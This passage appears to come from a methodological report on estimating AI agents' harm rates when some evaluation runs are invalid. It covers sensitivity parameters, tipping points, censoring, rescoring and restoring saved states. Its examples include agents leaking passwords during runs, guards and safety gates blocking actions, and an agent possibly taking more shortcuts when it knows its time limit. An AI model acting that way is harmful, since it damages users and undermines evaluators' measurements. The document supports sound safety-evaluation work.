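The valid-only rate equals the harm rate across all runs only if invalid runs were harmful as often as valid ones, while the missing-outcome bounds allow for any harm rate among the invalid runs. Many evaluators believe something in between, such as that invalid runs were harmful more often than valid ones but far from always. In a sensitivity analysis, evaluators express such a belief as a number, the sensitivity parameter, and recalculate the overall harm rate for a range of its values.

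Evaluators cannot determine that number from the recorded outcomes. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) therefore recommends that trialists always report how their results depend on assumptions about the missing data.

### The ratio model

The simplest parameter is the ratio k between the two harm rates, so that p₀ = k p₁. Substituting this into θ = r p₁ + (1 − r) p₀ gives

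θ(k) = p₁[r + (1 − r)k].

In the 200-run example, this is 0.075 × (0.8 + 0.2k), or 6% plus 1.5 percentage points for each unit of k:

| k | Harmful runs among the 40 invalid ones | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 3 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 9% |
| 2.67 | 8 | 10% |
| 3 | 9 | 10.5% |
| 13.33 | 40 | 26% |

Suppose the evaluators want to claim that the harm rate is below 10%. The tipping point is the value of k at which this claim fails. For a limit c, it is

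k* = (c − r p₁)/((1 − r)p₁),

which here is 0.04/0.015, or 2.67. In counts, the claim fails if cN − h = 8 of the 40 invalid runs were harmful. The count is often easier to judge than the ratio, because a reader can look at the list of failed runs and ask whether eight of them could have ended in harm.

This tipping point applies only to the estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the valid runs is 4.3% to 12.7%, so the evaluators could not rule out a long-run rate above 10% even if the invalid runs were just like the valid ones (k = 1). In comparisons, too, the confidence interval usually includes zero before the estimate reaches it. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* gives a simulated example in which patients rate their own health. The treatment's estimated benefit fell to zero when missing patients in the treated group were assumed to score 7.2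 points worse than predicted, but the confidence interval already included zero at 4.7 points.

The ratio model fails when evaluators have recorded no harm, because k times zero is zero for every k. They can then vary p₀ directly or state the tipping point as a count.

### The odds-ratio model

The ratio model also breaks down when harm is common. In the evaluation by Zhou and colleagues, 69.4% of the conclusive runs were unsafe, so k = 2 would mean that 139% of the inconclusive runs were unsafe. Statisticians who pool clinical trials avoid this by comparing odds. White and Higgins (2009), in *Meta-analysis with missing data*, use the informative missingness odds ratio, which they credit to a 2008 paper they wrote with Angela Wood. If λ is this odds ratio, then

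p₀/(1 − p₀) = λ × p₁/(1 − p₁), so p₀ = λp₁/(1 − p₁ + λp₁).

The resulting p₀ always lies between 0 and 1. In Zhou and colleagues' data, λ = 2 gives an unsafe rate of 82% among the inconclusive runs. A λ of 0 gives the lower missing-outcome bound, a λ of 1 gives the valid-only rate, and letting λ grow without limit gives the upper bound.

In the 200-run example, λ = 2 gives an overall harm rate of 8.8% and λ = 3 gives 9.9%. The tipping point is λ = 3.08, which again corresponds to eight harmful runs among the invalid ones. The values of k and λ are close when harm is rare in both groups and diverge as p₀ rises. If half of the invalid runs were harmful, k would be 6.67 and λ would be 12.33.

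The odds ratio can also describe how harm affects the chance that a run is invalid. It equals the odds that a harmful run is invalid divided by the odds that a harmless run is invalid. If eight invalid runs were harmful, the agent caused harm in 20 runs, of which eight (40%) were invalid. Of the other 180 runs, 32 (17.8%) were invalid. Dividing 8/12 by 32/148 gives an odds ratio of 3.08. For the harm rate to reach 10%, harmful runs would have to be invalid about 2.25 times as often as harmless ones. An engineer who knows how the sandbox fails may find this comparison easier to judge than the harm rate among invalid runs.

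Experts can also give their opinion as a count. *Dealing with missing outcome data in meta‐analysis* (Mavridis and White, 2019) describes a group of 100 patients in which 40 recovered, 20 did not and 40 have no recorded outcome. If an expert thinks that ten of the missing patients recovered, the implied odds of recovery are 10/30 among the missing patients, compared with 40/20 among the observed patients, so the odds ratio is 1/6.

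### A tipping-point grid for two agents

A comparison needs a separate parameter for each agent, because their runs may fail for different reasons. Take the agent in the 200-run example as A, and as B the second agent from the previous section, with 30 harmful, 160 harmless and 10 invalid runs. The worst-case bounds on A's harm rate minus B's run from −14 to +11 percentage points, so they do not settle which agent is safer. This grid gives the difference for various values of k_A and k_B:

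| | k_B = 0 | k_B = 1 | k_B = 2 | k_B = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k_A = 1 | −7.5 | −8.3 | −9.1 | −10.7 |
| k_A = 2 | −6.0 | −6.8 | −7.6 | −9.2 |
| k_A = 4 | −3.0 | −3.8 | −4.6 | −6.2 |
| k_A = 6 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −3.2 |
| k_A = 8 | +3.0 | +2.2 | +1.4 | −0.2 |

A has the lower harm rate unless the rate among its invalid runs was at least six times the rate among its valid ones, which would mean that 18 of its 40 invalid runs were harmful. The factor would have to be even higher if any of B's invalid runs were harmful. Evaluators who consider a factor of six implausible can conclude that A was safer on these runs, though the worst-case bounds alone would not support that conclusion.

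The two parameters must be free to move in opposite directions, as with the worst-case bounds on a difference. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports each effect with the failed runs dropped, with all of them counted as harmless, and with all of them counted as attacks. In that paper, Haiku 4.5 failed to produce a usable plan in 4.1% of runs in one condition and 5.9% in another. Switching every failed run from harmless to attack changes the difference between these conditions by only 1.8 percentage points, while the worst-case bounds on it are 10 points wide.

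Clinical trialists use two-way grids for this reason. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* uses the evoke and evoke+ trials as examples, and their statistical plan included two-way tipping-point analyses, in which statisticians fill in the missing results and then make them progressively worse until the conclusion changes.

### Choosing a plausible range

Whether a tipping point of 2.67 is reassuring depends on how large k could plausibly be. The causes of failure are a good place to start, because a provider outage and a wrecked sandbox call for different assumptions. White and Higgins allow a separate odds ratio for each cause. The equivalent formula for the ratio model is

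θ = [h + p₁(m₁k₁ + m₂k₂ + …)]/N,

where m₁ is the number of runs that failed for the first cause and k₁ is their ratio. Suppose the 40 invalid runs had three causes:

| Cause | Runs | Range for k | Expected harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider outage before the agent acted | 24 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Time limit shorter than in deployment | 10 | 0.5 to 3 | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| Sandbox crash while the agent was changing files | 6 | 0 to 13.3 | 0 to 6 |

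The overall harm rate is then between 7.1% and 11.0%, even though the evaluators assumed nothing about the six crashes. If no more than three of the crashed runs were harmful, the rate stays below 10% throughout the ranges in the table. The crashes are therefore the first runs to investigate, and any surviving logs could narrow their range.

This approach depends on good records of why outcomes are missing. The National Research Council's panel asks trialists to document the reason for every missing outcome, but many agent evaluations do not publish even basic distinctions. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), 79 of 102 evaluations did not separate runs that exhausted their budget from runs that failed. Sometimes the cause cannot be recovered. Wang and colleagues had no AgentHarm score for Command-R because they could not distinguish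 the model's behaviour from a routing fault in the saved record.

If evaluators can't sort the failures by cause, they can still assume a limit on how many were related to harm. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* develops bounds for data in which only some of the missing outcomes are missing for reasons related to the outcome itself. Suppose at most ten of the 40 failures were related to harm and the other 30 were harmful at the same rate as the valid runs. Those 30 would add an expected 2.25 harmful runs and the ten would add between zero and ten, so the overall rate would be between 7.1% and 12.1%. It would stay below 10% if no more than five failures were related to harm.

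Differences among the valid runs give a rough idea of how large k might be. In the evaluation by Zhou and colleagues, 40% of the conclusive runs that failed their task were unsafe, compared with 71% of those that completed it. Most of the inconclusive runs were unfinished. If inconclusive runs were unsafe as often as conclusive runs with the same completion status, about 42% of them were unsafe, and k is about 0.6. This estimate is rough because a lost workspace differs from an ordinary unfinished task, but it suggests that k can be below 1.

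Experts may prefer to express their uncertainty as probabilities, which Mavridis and White translate into a normal distribution for the logarithm of the odds ratio. Suppose experts on the 200-run example give a one-in-six chance that λ is below 1 and a one-in-six chance that it is above 4. This implies about a 27% chance that λ exceeds its tipping point of 3.08. That figure reflects the experts' opinion about the invalid runs, and different experts could give a very different one.

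Evaluators should choose the range before they see the results, or they may be tempted to stop just short of the tipping point. Mavridis and White recommend defining sensitivity analyses in advance to avoid data dredging (trying many analyses and reporting the convenient ones). In one experiment in *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, the researchers froze their analysis plan and code before seeing results. All 2,784 runs had a score, so the way void runs were counted did not affect the results. In the benchmark's earlier runs, which the researchers score in pairs, counting pairs with a void run as failures lowered the models' scores by 0.2 to 7.7 points.

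### The law of decreasing credibility

Narrower ranges for k give narrower ranges for the harm rate:

| Assumption | Harm rate in the 200-run example |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 26% |
| k is at most 5 | 6% to 13.5% |
| k is between 1 and 3 | 7.5% to 10.5% |
| k is exactly 1 | 7.5% |

Each assumption in the table is stronger than the one above it, so fewer readers will accept it. Manski's law of decreasing credibility is that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025) describes this as a trade-off between how informative a result is and how credible it is.

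The law is a reason to start with no assumptions and add them one at a time, so that readers can stop at the last one they accept. It does not determine which row to choose. In this example, someone who accepts only that k is at most 5 has no basis for claiming a harm rate below 10%.

### Multiple imputation and weighting

Multiple imputation and inverse-probability weighting are two standard methods for producing a single estimate from incomplete data. In their usual form, both assume that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded facts.

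In multiple imputation, analysts use the valid runs to predict the missing outcomes. In the earlier example with short and long tasks, all 40 invalid runs were on long tasks, and 15% of the valid long runs were harmful. The analysts would give each invalid run a random outcome, with a 15% chance of harm, and repeat this to create perhaps 20 completed datasets. The average harm rate across these datasets would be about 9%. The variation between datasets reflects uncertainty about the missing outcomes, and the analysts add it to the ordinary sampling error.

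Inverse-probability weighting weights each valid run by 1 divided by the chance that a run like it is valid. Long runs were valid 60% of the time, so each valid one counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.67, runs. The nine harmful long runs count as 15 and the three harmful short ones still count as three, which gives 18 out of 200, or 9% again. Weighting requires a good model of which runs fail, rather than the good model of harm that imputation requires. It becomes unstable when few comparable runs are valid. If only two of the 100 long runs had been valid, each would have counted as 50.

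An evaluator can defend either method if the runs failed because a server drops long jobs regardless of what the agent is doing, but can defend neither if the agent's own actions crashed the sandbox and the records do not show what it was doing. Recording more facts that predict both harm and failure, such as the number of commands the agent had run, makes the missing-at-random assumption more plausible.

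Outcomes can be missing at random even when the missing cases differ greatly from the complete ones. The National Research Council's panel describes a trial of two blood-pressure drugs in which 94 of the 429 patients moved to a separate phase because their diastolic pressure exceeded 110 at an interim visit. These patients had higher blood pressure than the others, but the reading that triggered the move was on record, so the panel classes their later outcomes as missing at random. The same applies when a harness stops every run once its logged spending reaches a cap. But because no valid run reaches the cap, there are no comparable runs to reweight, and imputation has to extrapolate from cheaper ones.

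Filling in each missing outcome once and treating it as observed data overstates precision. If evaluators mark three of the 40 invalid runs as harmful and the rest as harmless, the harm rate stays at 7.5%, but the confidence interval narrows from 4.3%–12.7% to 4.6%–12.0% even though they have learned nothing new.

Sensitivity parameters can also test these methods. If invalid long runs were k times as likely to be harmful as valid long runs, the overall rate would be (12 + 6k)/200. This reaches 10% at k = 1.33, compared with k = 2.67 in the ratio model for all runs, although both require eight harmful invalid runs. The tipping point is lower because k now compares invalid runs with valid long runs, which were twice as likely to be harmful as the average valid run. Evaluators who report a value of k therefore need to say which valid runs they used for comparison.

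### Useless bounds or arbitrary parameters?

Clinical statisticians often object that worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful. Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, consider the extreme cases "rather unlikely", especially when many outcomes are missing. They pooled 17 trials of haloperidol, a schizophrenia drug. Among patients with known outcomes, improvement was 1.57 times as common with the drug as with a placebo. The worst case, which assumes that every missing patient on haloperidol failed to improve and every missing patient on placebo improved, reduced this ratio to 0.94. They also tried assuming that the odds of improvement for missing patients were either twice or half the odds for patients with known outcomes in the same group. Across all four combinations, the ratio stayed between 1.41 and 1.76,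 and the confidence interval excluded 1 each time.

Defenders of the bounds can reply that they are often narrow enough to support a conclusion. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests how well language models predict the answers of 430 people. The researchers let the error on each missing prediction take any value from its minimum to its maximum, and the bounds still excluded zero in 256 of 270 comparisons. Adding chance error reduced this to 102. The primary intervals, which leave out the bounds, excluded zero in 117. Chance error therefore left many more comparisons inconclusive than the missing predictions did. Where bounds are too wide to support a conclusion, defenders can add that readers should know any firmer conclusion depends on an assumption.

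Sensitivity parameters can be criticised as arbitrary, because the recorded outcomes do not favour k = 2 over k = 5, and an evaluator who wants a reassuring result can choose a range that provides one. But dropping the invalid runs also assumes a value, k = 1, which the data can't confirm either. Reporting the tipping point avoids much of the problem, because the evaluator does not have to choose a value and readers can apply their own judgment.

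Analysts still need judgment when plausible assumptions about the missing outcomes lead to different conclusions. *Ovulation triggers in unassisted reproduction, an old question still unanswered* pools four trials of drugs that trigger ovulation. The main analysis found no clear effect on pregnancy, with an odds ratio of 1.23 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.66). The odds ratio would be 1.47 (1.27 to 1.69), which is evidence of a benefit, if the odds of pregnancy among missing patients were double those of observed patients in the treated group and half in the untreated group. Reversing the assumptions gives an odds ratio of 1.04.

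The National Research Council's panel suggests treating a result as equivocal if plausible parameter values could overturn it, and giving little weight to extreme assumptions. By that standard, the claim that the agent in the 200-run example causes harm in under 10% of runs is equivocal for anyone who considers k = 3 plausible.

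## Narrowing the bounds with logs, audits and partial runs

A sensitivity analysis relies on a guess about the invalid runs, but evaluators can often replace part of that guess with evidence. In the 200-run example, each invalid run found to be harmful raises the lower bound by half a percentage point, and each one found to be harmless lowers the upper bound by the same amount. The evidence can come from partial logs, from runs that reached a time limit, from rescoring, or from differences between model providers. Using it still requires assumptions about how the evaluation worked, but evaluators can partly check them.

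### Harm recorded before the failure

An irreversible harm settles a run's outcome even if the run later breaks. Suppose evaluators search the partial logs of the 40 invalid runs and find that in five of them the agent had already sent a password to an outside server. That makes 17 harmful runs and leaves 35 with unknown outcomes, so the lower bound rises from 6% to 8.5% and the upper bound stays at 26%.

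The upper bound stays the same because it already counted those five runs as harmful. To lower it, evaluators have to show that a run would have stayed harmless, and a clean log up to the crash doesn't show that. A clean log would be enough if the agent had finished all its work and only its closing message was missing.

Reversible harm is harder to settle. Suppose that in four other runs the agent had overwritten a file the user wanted to keep. If harm depends on the state at the end of the run, these four outcomes remain unknown, because the agent might have restored the file. Feng and colleagues also count repaired harms, so under their rule the four runs are harmful and the bounds become 10.5% to 26%. Evaluators who expect many crashes therefore have a practical reason to define harm as an event, if that definition suits their question.

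Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use such a definition in *AGENT-RISK*, which estimates from existing logs how a change to an agent, such as a stricter safety check, would affect its harm rate. In their tests of coding agents, harm means that the agent carried out an action that broke one of four rules, for example by using the network or changing files outside its working folders. If the check of the machine's state fails, they treat the outcome as unknown unless a violation is already on record. They keep runs with unknown outcomes in the denominator and report the harm rate as a range. In one set of 1,400 paired runs, a disk fault left seven runs without an outcome, and they give the harm rate with the new safety check as 22.4% to 22.6%.

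A log is more useful if it shows when the harm happened. Suppose evaluators want to know what the harm rate would have been if a guard had stopped each run at its first suspicious action. The guard would have prevented only the harm that came after that action. If the log has a single yes-or-no entry for the whole run, evaluators can't tell whether the harm came before or after. From 300 logged runs with the harm recorded step by step, Zhao and colleagues could certify with 95% confidence that the harm rate under such a guard was at most 6.4%. Without the timing, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%. For a stronger agent with a higher harm rate, the rate under a guard could have been anywhere from 18.9% to 33.1% without the timing, before allowing for chance error.

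A step-by-step record can also make a crashed run usable. If users' agents will stop after 15 steps and the sandbox crashed at step 18, the record still shows the outcome at step 15.

### Time limits as censoring

If a run is still going when it reaches its limit, evaluators know that it has caused no harm so far, but they don't know whether it would have caused harm later. Statisticians call such a run right-censored. This matters only if users will let the agent work longer than the evaluators did, since otherwise the state at the limit is the outcome.

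Suppose users will give an agent 20 minutes. To save money, evaluators pick 200 of 400 planned runs at random and limit them to 10 minutes, while the other 200 get the full 20:

| | First 10 minutes | Next 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs under way at the start | 400 | 80 |
| Ended in harm | 20 | 8 |
| Finished without harm | 220 | 60 |
| Still going at the end | 160 | 12 |

Of the 160 runs still going after 10 minutes, 80 had reached their limit, so the evaluators could follow only the other 80. If they treat the 80 censored runs as ordinary missing outcomes, the harm rate by minute 20 is between 28/400 and 108/400, or 7% to 27%.

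Because the limits were chosen at random, the evaluators can estimate the harm rate much more precisely. In the first 10 minutes, 5% of runs ended in harm. Another 40% were still going at minute 10, and of those that the evaluators could follow, 10% ended in harm during the next 10 minutes. The harm rate by minute 20, which statisticians call the cumulative incidence of harm, is therefore about 5% + 40% × 10% = 9%.

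*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* gives the general formula. Let e_t be the chance that a run still going at step t ends in harm at that step, and h_t the chance that it ends at that step for any reason. The cumulative incidence of harm by step K is

F(K) = e₁ + e₂(1 − h₁) + e₃(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) + …, up to the term for step K.

Each term is the chance that the run lasts until a given step and then ends in harm. In this model, finishing the task and stopping safely are competing events, because either one rules out later harm. Analysts who treat finished runs as censored would wrongly calculate 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5% in the example, because they would be assuming that the 220 runs that finished early could still have caused harm.

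Robot researchers face the same choice when they measure how long a task takes. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) timed a robot arm as it moved objects from one bin to another. If the arm drops an object outside its workspace, it can never place that object, so the attempt is recorded as finished with an infinite completion time. If time runs out while the arm is still working, the attempt is recorded as censored. Censoring the dropped objects too would make the robot look more reliable, because the estimate would assume that the arm could still have placed them.

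### Which stops qualify

The cumulative incidence is correct only if censored runs would have continued much like the runs that evaluators could follow. The competing-hazards paper therefore requires a limit that evaluators fix in advance and that does not depend on what happens during the run. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, split the requirement into two assumptions:

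- for a given task, the limit is unrelated to how long the run would need to reach its outcome;
- given everything on record up to the cut-off, the cut-off itself carries no further information about the outcome.

A fixed step limit meets both. Raghu and colleagues also accept a fixed compute budget, but this works best if evaluators measure progress in units of that budget. If the budget is 400,000 tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes) but the analysis counts steps, runs that use more tokens per step will reach the limit after fewer steps, and they may also cause harm at a different rate.

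A monitor that stops runs because they look dangerous does not stop them at random, and neither does a provider's safety filter. Parser failures are not random either, because they depend on what the agent wrote.

Evaluators can still include such runs by treating the failure as another way for a run to end and the harm outcome as unknown. Suppose eight of the 220 runs that finished in the first 10 minutes had instead ended in a parser failure. Those eight are 2% of all runs, so the harm rate by minute 20 would be between 9% and 11%. The time limit does not widen this range, because the random assignment accounts for it.

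Many evaluators count every run that reaches the limit as a failure. Raghu and colleagues show that this estimates the agent's chance of succeeding before the limit, which is lower than its chance of succeeding eventually. The equivalent for harm, counting the 80 censored runs as harmless, gives 7%, which is too low for users who will allow 20 minutes.

If all runs have the same limit, the cumulative incidence at that limit is the share of runs that have ended in harm. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran 84,540 trials in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. They recorded agents that never took the small reward as censored at step 20. Only 15 trials were invalid, too few to change the share of agents that took the small reward by even 0.02 percentage points.

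These estimates do not extend past the longest time limit. In the 400-run example, 6% of runs (40% × 12/80) would still be unfinished after 20 minutes, so the share that would eventually end in harm is between 9% and 15%. Extrapolating from a single rate is risky because agents with the same eventual share of harmful runs can reach it at different speeds. The competing-hazards paper compares two agents for which harm and completion are equally likely at every attempt, so half of each agent's runs would eventually end in harm. If harm and completion each have a 1% chance per attempt, 9.2% of runs end in harm within ten attempts. If each has a 10% chance, 44.6% do.

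An agent that knows it has only 10 minutes may take more shortcuts than one that knows it has 20, so the two groups in the example could already differ in the first 10 minutes. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the groups' harm rates over that period, or avoid it by not telling the agent its time limit. To use any of these methods, they also have to publish how and when each run ended. The competing-hazards paper found that none of 102 evaluations reported everything its full model needs, including attempts that the environment blocked.

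### Finishing a run from a saved state

If the harness saved the state of the environment before the failure, evaluators can restore it and let the agent continue. Unlike a retry, this keeps everything the agent had done up to that point. A continuation may not match what would have happened in the original run, but evaluators can use a set of continuations to estimate how often such runs end in harm.

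Zhao and colleagues tested this approach on two safety gates that refuse a risky action and let the agent try something else. Their log of 7,200 runs came from an agent whose actions were never refused, so it did not show what the agent would do after a refusal. They restored the saved state just before each action that a gate would have refused, continued the run with that gate in place, and compared the results with new runs that used the gate from the start:

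| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a refused action | 1,032 | 2,929 |
| Bounds on the harm rate from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Estimate after continuing those runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in new runs with the gate | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Gate 1 would have refused an action in 14% of the runs, but its bounds are only 10 points wide because in 4% of the runs the agent had already caused harm before the refusal, which settled the outcome. Continuing the saved runs took 15% as many model calls as testing both gates in new runs would have, not counting the calls used to produce the original log.

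The restored run has to behave as the original would have from that point, which means restoring the files, the agent's memory of its earlier steps and its remaining time. Starting afresh can change the measured harm rate. In another of the researchers' experiments, one agent handed a half-finished task to a second agent, which caused harm in 11.5% of runs. When they tested the second agent from the saved handover, it caused harm in 11.8% to 11.9% of runs, but from a clean workspace it did so in 17.8%. The researchers checked only the files in the restored states, so they could have missed a difference elsewhere.

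If the agent's behaviour caused a crash, the continued run may crash again, and its outcome will still be missing. Evaluators who repair the sandbox first may get an outcome, but only if the saved state comes from before the damage.

The paper also gives a minimum for how many continuations a decision needs. Let q₀ be the share of runs already known to be harmful, m̄ the share still unresolved, and c the limit that the harm rate must stay below. The tipping point for the harm rate among the unresolved runs is then (c − q₀)/m̄. In the 200-run example, with a 10% limit, this is 20%, the same eight of 40 invalid runs as before. If restored runs may misstate the harm rate by up to γ, the evaluators have to show that it is below the stricter threshold p̄ = 20% − γ. The expected number of continuations is at least

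kl(1 − β, α)/kl(p₀, p̄), where kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Here α is the accepted chance of wrongly approving an agent at the limit, and 1 − β is the desired chance of approving a safe one. The formula assumes independent runs and treats the 6% and 20% shares as known. Suppose the true harm rate among the unresolved runs is 5%, α is 5% and 1 − β is 90%. With perfect restoration, the minimum is about 25 continuations. Testing the agent from scratch would take at least 430 runs, because a true overall rate of 7% is hard to distinguish from 10%. If restoration could be off by five percentage points, the minimum rises to 47 continuations, more than the 40 runs available. If it could be off by 15 points, no number of continuations would be enough.

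### Rescoring a random sample

If only the judge failed, evaluators can rescore the runs from their records. If rescoring takes an expert several hours per run, evaluators can rescore a random sample to estimate p₀, the harm rate among invalid runs.

Suppose all 40 invalid runs in the 200-run example failed because of the judge. Evaluators draw ten of them at random, and experts find harm in two. The estimate of p₀ is then 20%, and the overall harm rate is about 6% + 0.2 × 20% = 10%. Larger samples give more precise results:

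| Runs rescored | Found harmful | Missing-outcome bounds | Estimated harm rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6% to 26% | – | – |
| 10 | 2 | 7% to 22% | 10% | 7% to 16% |
| 20 | 4 | 8% to 18% | 10% | 8% to 13% |
| 40 | 8 | 10% | 10% | none needed |

The confidence interval is narrower than the bounds because it relies on the sample being random. It comes from the exact probabilities of drawing that many harmful runs from a group of 40. It covers only the error from sampling the invalid runs, not the chance error in the 200 planned runs.

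Choosing runs at random removes the need to assume why the judge failed. If experts pick the shortest or most readable logs, they can bring back the bias that the audit was meant to remove. A run with an incomplete record must also stay in the sample, because replacing it with an easier one would hide the missing outcome. If one of the ten runs can't be scored, p₀ is estimated at 20% to 30% and the overall harm rate at 10% to 12%.

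When runs failed for several reasons, evaluators can group them by reason, sample each group separately, and spend more of the experts' time on the groups where harm is plausible. The experts should not know which agent produced a run. Mixing in some valid runs lets evaluators check how often the experts disagree with the original scoring.

### A judge that ran out of space

In the 80-run study by Singh and Srinivasa, the judge that failed was part of the guard and did not score harm. It received 18 calls and blocked the action in six. In the other 12, the guard could not extract a verdict from the judge's reply and blocked the action by default.

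The researchers had not saved the judge's replies. They reconstructed all 18 inputs and sent each one to the judge twice, with different limits on reply length. At the original limit of 256 tokens, the same 12 calls failed because the judge ran out of tokens before completing its verdict. At 2,048 tokens, all 18 replies contained a verdict, and none was longer than 420 tokens. Every verdict was to block the action.

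The replay explains the failure well, but it doesn't directly show whether the 12 runs ended in harm, because the judge did not determine that. Apart from their scoring rule, Singh and Srinivasa had two good reasons to leave the outcomes blank. They chose the longer limit after seeing the failures, and the original replies no longer existed.

Still, the researchers could have concluded more from the replay. A working judge would apparently have blocked the same 12 actions that the guard blocked by default. If the agent reacts the same way to both kinds of refusal, each run ended in the state that a working guard would have produced. The researchers had the final files for all 80 runs, so they could have left the missing outcomes blank in the main analysis and added a second analysis that scored the 12 runs from the saved records. For some configurations, this would have replaced bounds up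 to 42 percentage points wide with a single figure that depends on a fairly mild assumption.

Their scoring program also checks the guard before it looks for harm. If the judge fails, the program returns no outcome, even when the receiving server's log contains a leaked secret. Reversing the order would count any leak that happened before the judge failed, which could raise the lower bound.

### Providers assigned at random

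Evaluators can also narrow the bounds without recovering a single outcome if they assign runs to different infrastructure at random. Suppose they send 100 runs to each of two model providers:

| Provider | Harmful | Harmless | Invalid | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 75 | 15 | 10% to 25% |
| B | 8 | 84 | 8 | 8% to 16% |

If the agent's true harm rate is the same with both providers, it must lie in both ranges, so it is between 10% and 16%. Econometricians call this an intersection bound. Pooling the 200 runs gives a wider range, 9% to 20.5%, because it doesn't use the assumption that the two groups have the same harm rate.

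The method assumes that the provider can affect whether a run is valid but not whether the agent would cause harm (the exclusion assumption). Random assignment makes the tasks comparable but does not guarantee that this assumption holds. One provider may serve a compressed version of the model, filter dangerous requests, or respond so slowly that the agent gets less done. Zhao and colleagues treat the way a model is served as part of the test setup because grouping requests on a server can change the model's output.

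If the two ranges do not overlap, either the exclusion assumption is wrong or chance error has separated them. Overlap does not confirm the assumption, since the harm rates could differ and still fall within both ranges. Chance also tends to make the intersection too narrow, because it is formed from the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of ten harmful runs against eight, so the 10% lower limit is less certain than it appears.

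The bounds narrow most when one provider loses very few runs. If a provider lost none, its harm rate would match the rate for the whole evaluation, apart from chance error. Evaluators who can't afford highly reliable infrastructure for every run could therefore assign a random share of runs to it and use the results to narrow the bounds for the rest.

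## Why these bounds are not confidence intervals

Missing-outcome bounds can be mistaken for a confidence interval because both run from a low percentage to a high one. Readers who confuse the two may think they know the harm rate far more precisely than they do. In an early pilot of their safeguards, Singh and Srinivasa planned 14 attack runs for the configuration in which the harness sends approved requests on the agent's behalf. Thirteen runs have a recorded outcome, and two of those were harmful. The other run left only a workspace folder, with no transcript or request log. The harm rate in the 14 planned runs is therefore either 2/14 or 3/14 (14% or 21%). To prevent confusion, they label this range "missing-outcome bounds, not confidence intervals".

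For the same configuration, with two harmful runs out of 13, the Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 45%, and even that assumes the runs are independent. The bounds are seven points wide because one outcome out of 14 is missing, while the confidence interval is 43 points wide because 13 runs are too few to estimate precisely how the agent would behave over many more. Singh and Srinivasa give no confidence interval for the pilot because they wrote its seven scenarios by hand and do not treat them as a sample from a wider set.

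### Four differences

The identification region of the harm rate θ is the set of values consistent with the stated assumptions and the long-run shares of harmful, harmless and invalid runs. With no assumptions about the invalid runs, it extends from the long-run share of harmful runs to the combined long-run share of harmful and invalid runs. This range would remain even after infinitely many runs. With a finite number of runs, evaluators can only estimate its two ends, using h/N and (h + m)/N.

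| | Missing-outcome bounds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many runs | Same width, if the same share fails | About a third as wide |
| Coverage probability | None | 95% of repeated samples |
| Midpoint | No special meaning | At or near the estimate |
| What narrows the range | Recovered outcomes or stronger assumptions | More independent runs |

If the 200-run example had 20,000 planned runs with the same shares of harmful, harmless and missing outcomes, the bounds would still be 6% and 26%, but the confidence interval for the valid-only rate would narrow from 4.3%–12.7% to 7.1%–7.9%.

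The bounds always contain the harm rate for the planned runs if the recorded outcomes are correct, but they can miss the long-run rate. If all invalid runs are harmful, the long-run rate equals the true upper bound, and the estimated upper bound will fall below it by chance about half the time. If the long-run rate is far from both true bounds, the estimated bounds will almost always contain it. Evaluators don't know which case applies, so they can't say what percentage of the time the bounds would contain the long-run rate.

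New runs, like retries, cannot recover an old run's missing outcome. Singh and Srinivasa later repeated their whole pilot and got an outcome for all 110 runs. The mediated configuration again had two harmful attack runs out of 14. They note that the new runs leave the original result at either 2/14 or 3/14.

### Common misreadings

It is wrong to say "We are 95% sure that the harm rate is between 6% and 26%" because the bounds are calculated without using probability. The statement also implies a 5% chance that the rate for the 200 runs lies outside the bounds, which is impossible if the recorded outcomes are correct.

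All values between the bounds fit the recorded outcomes equally well, so it is also a mistake to take the midpoint, 16%, as the best guess. In many confidence intervals, by contrast, values near the middle fit the data better than values near the ends.

Readers may also mistake the upper bound for a finding that this much harm occurred. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) bounds how many simulated patients a change of treatment would harm. It describes an upper bound as "a worst compatible probability", which is not evidence that harm was that common.

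### A confidence limit at each end

Evaluators who want to draw conclusions about the long-run rate need a range that allows for both missing outcomes and chance error. The simplest method has three steps:

1. Count the invalid runs as harmless and compute the lower 95% confidence limit for h/N.
2. Count them as harmful and compute the upper 95% confidence limit for (h + m)/N.
3. Report the range from the lower limit to the upper one.

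In the 200-run example, Wilson's method gives a lower limit of 3.5% for 12 harmful runs out of 200 and an upper limit of 32.5% for 52 out of 200. The combined range, often called an outer interval, is 3.5% to 32.5%. Each limit has about a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the interval contains the whole identification region in about 95% of repeated samples or more. The interval is 29 points wide, with 20 points due to missing outcomes and nine to chance error. With the same shares, 20,000 runs would narrow the interval to 5.7% to 26.6%, but adding more runs could never make it narrower than 20 points.

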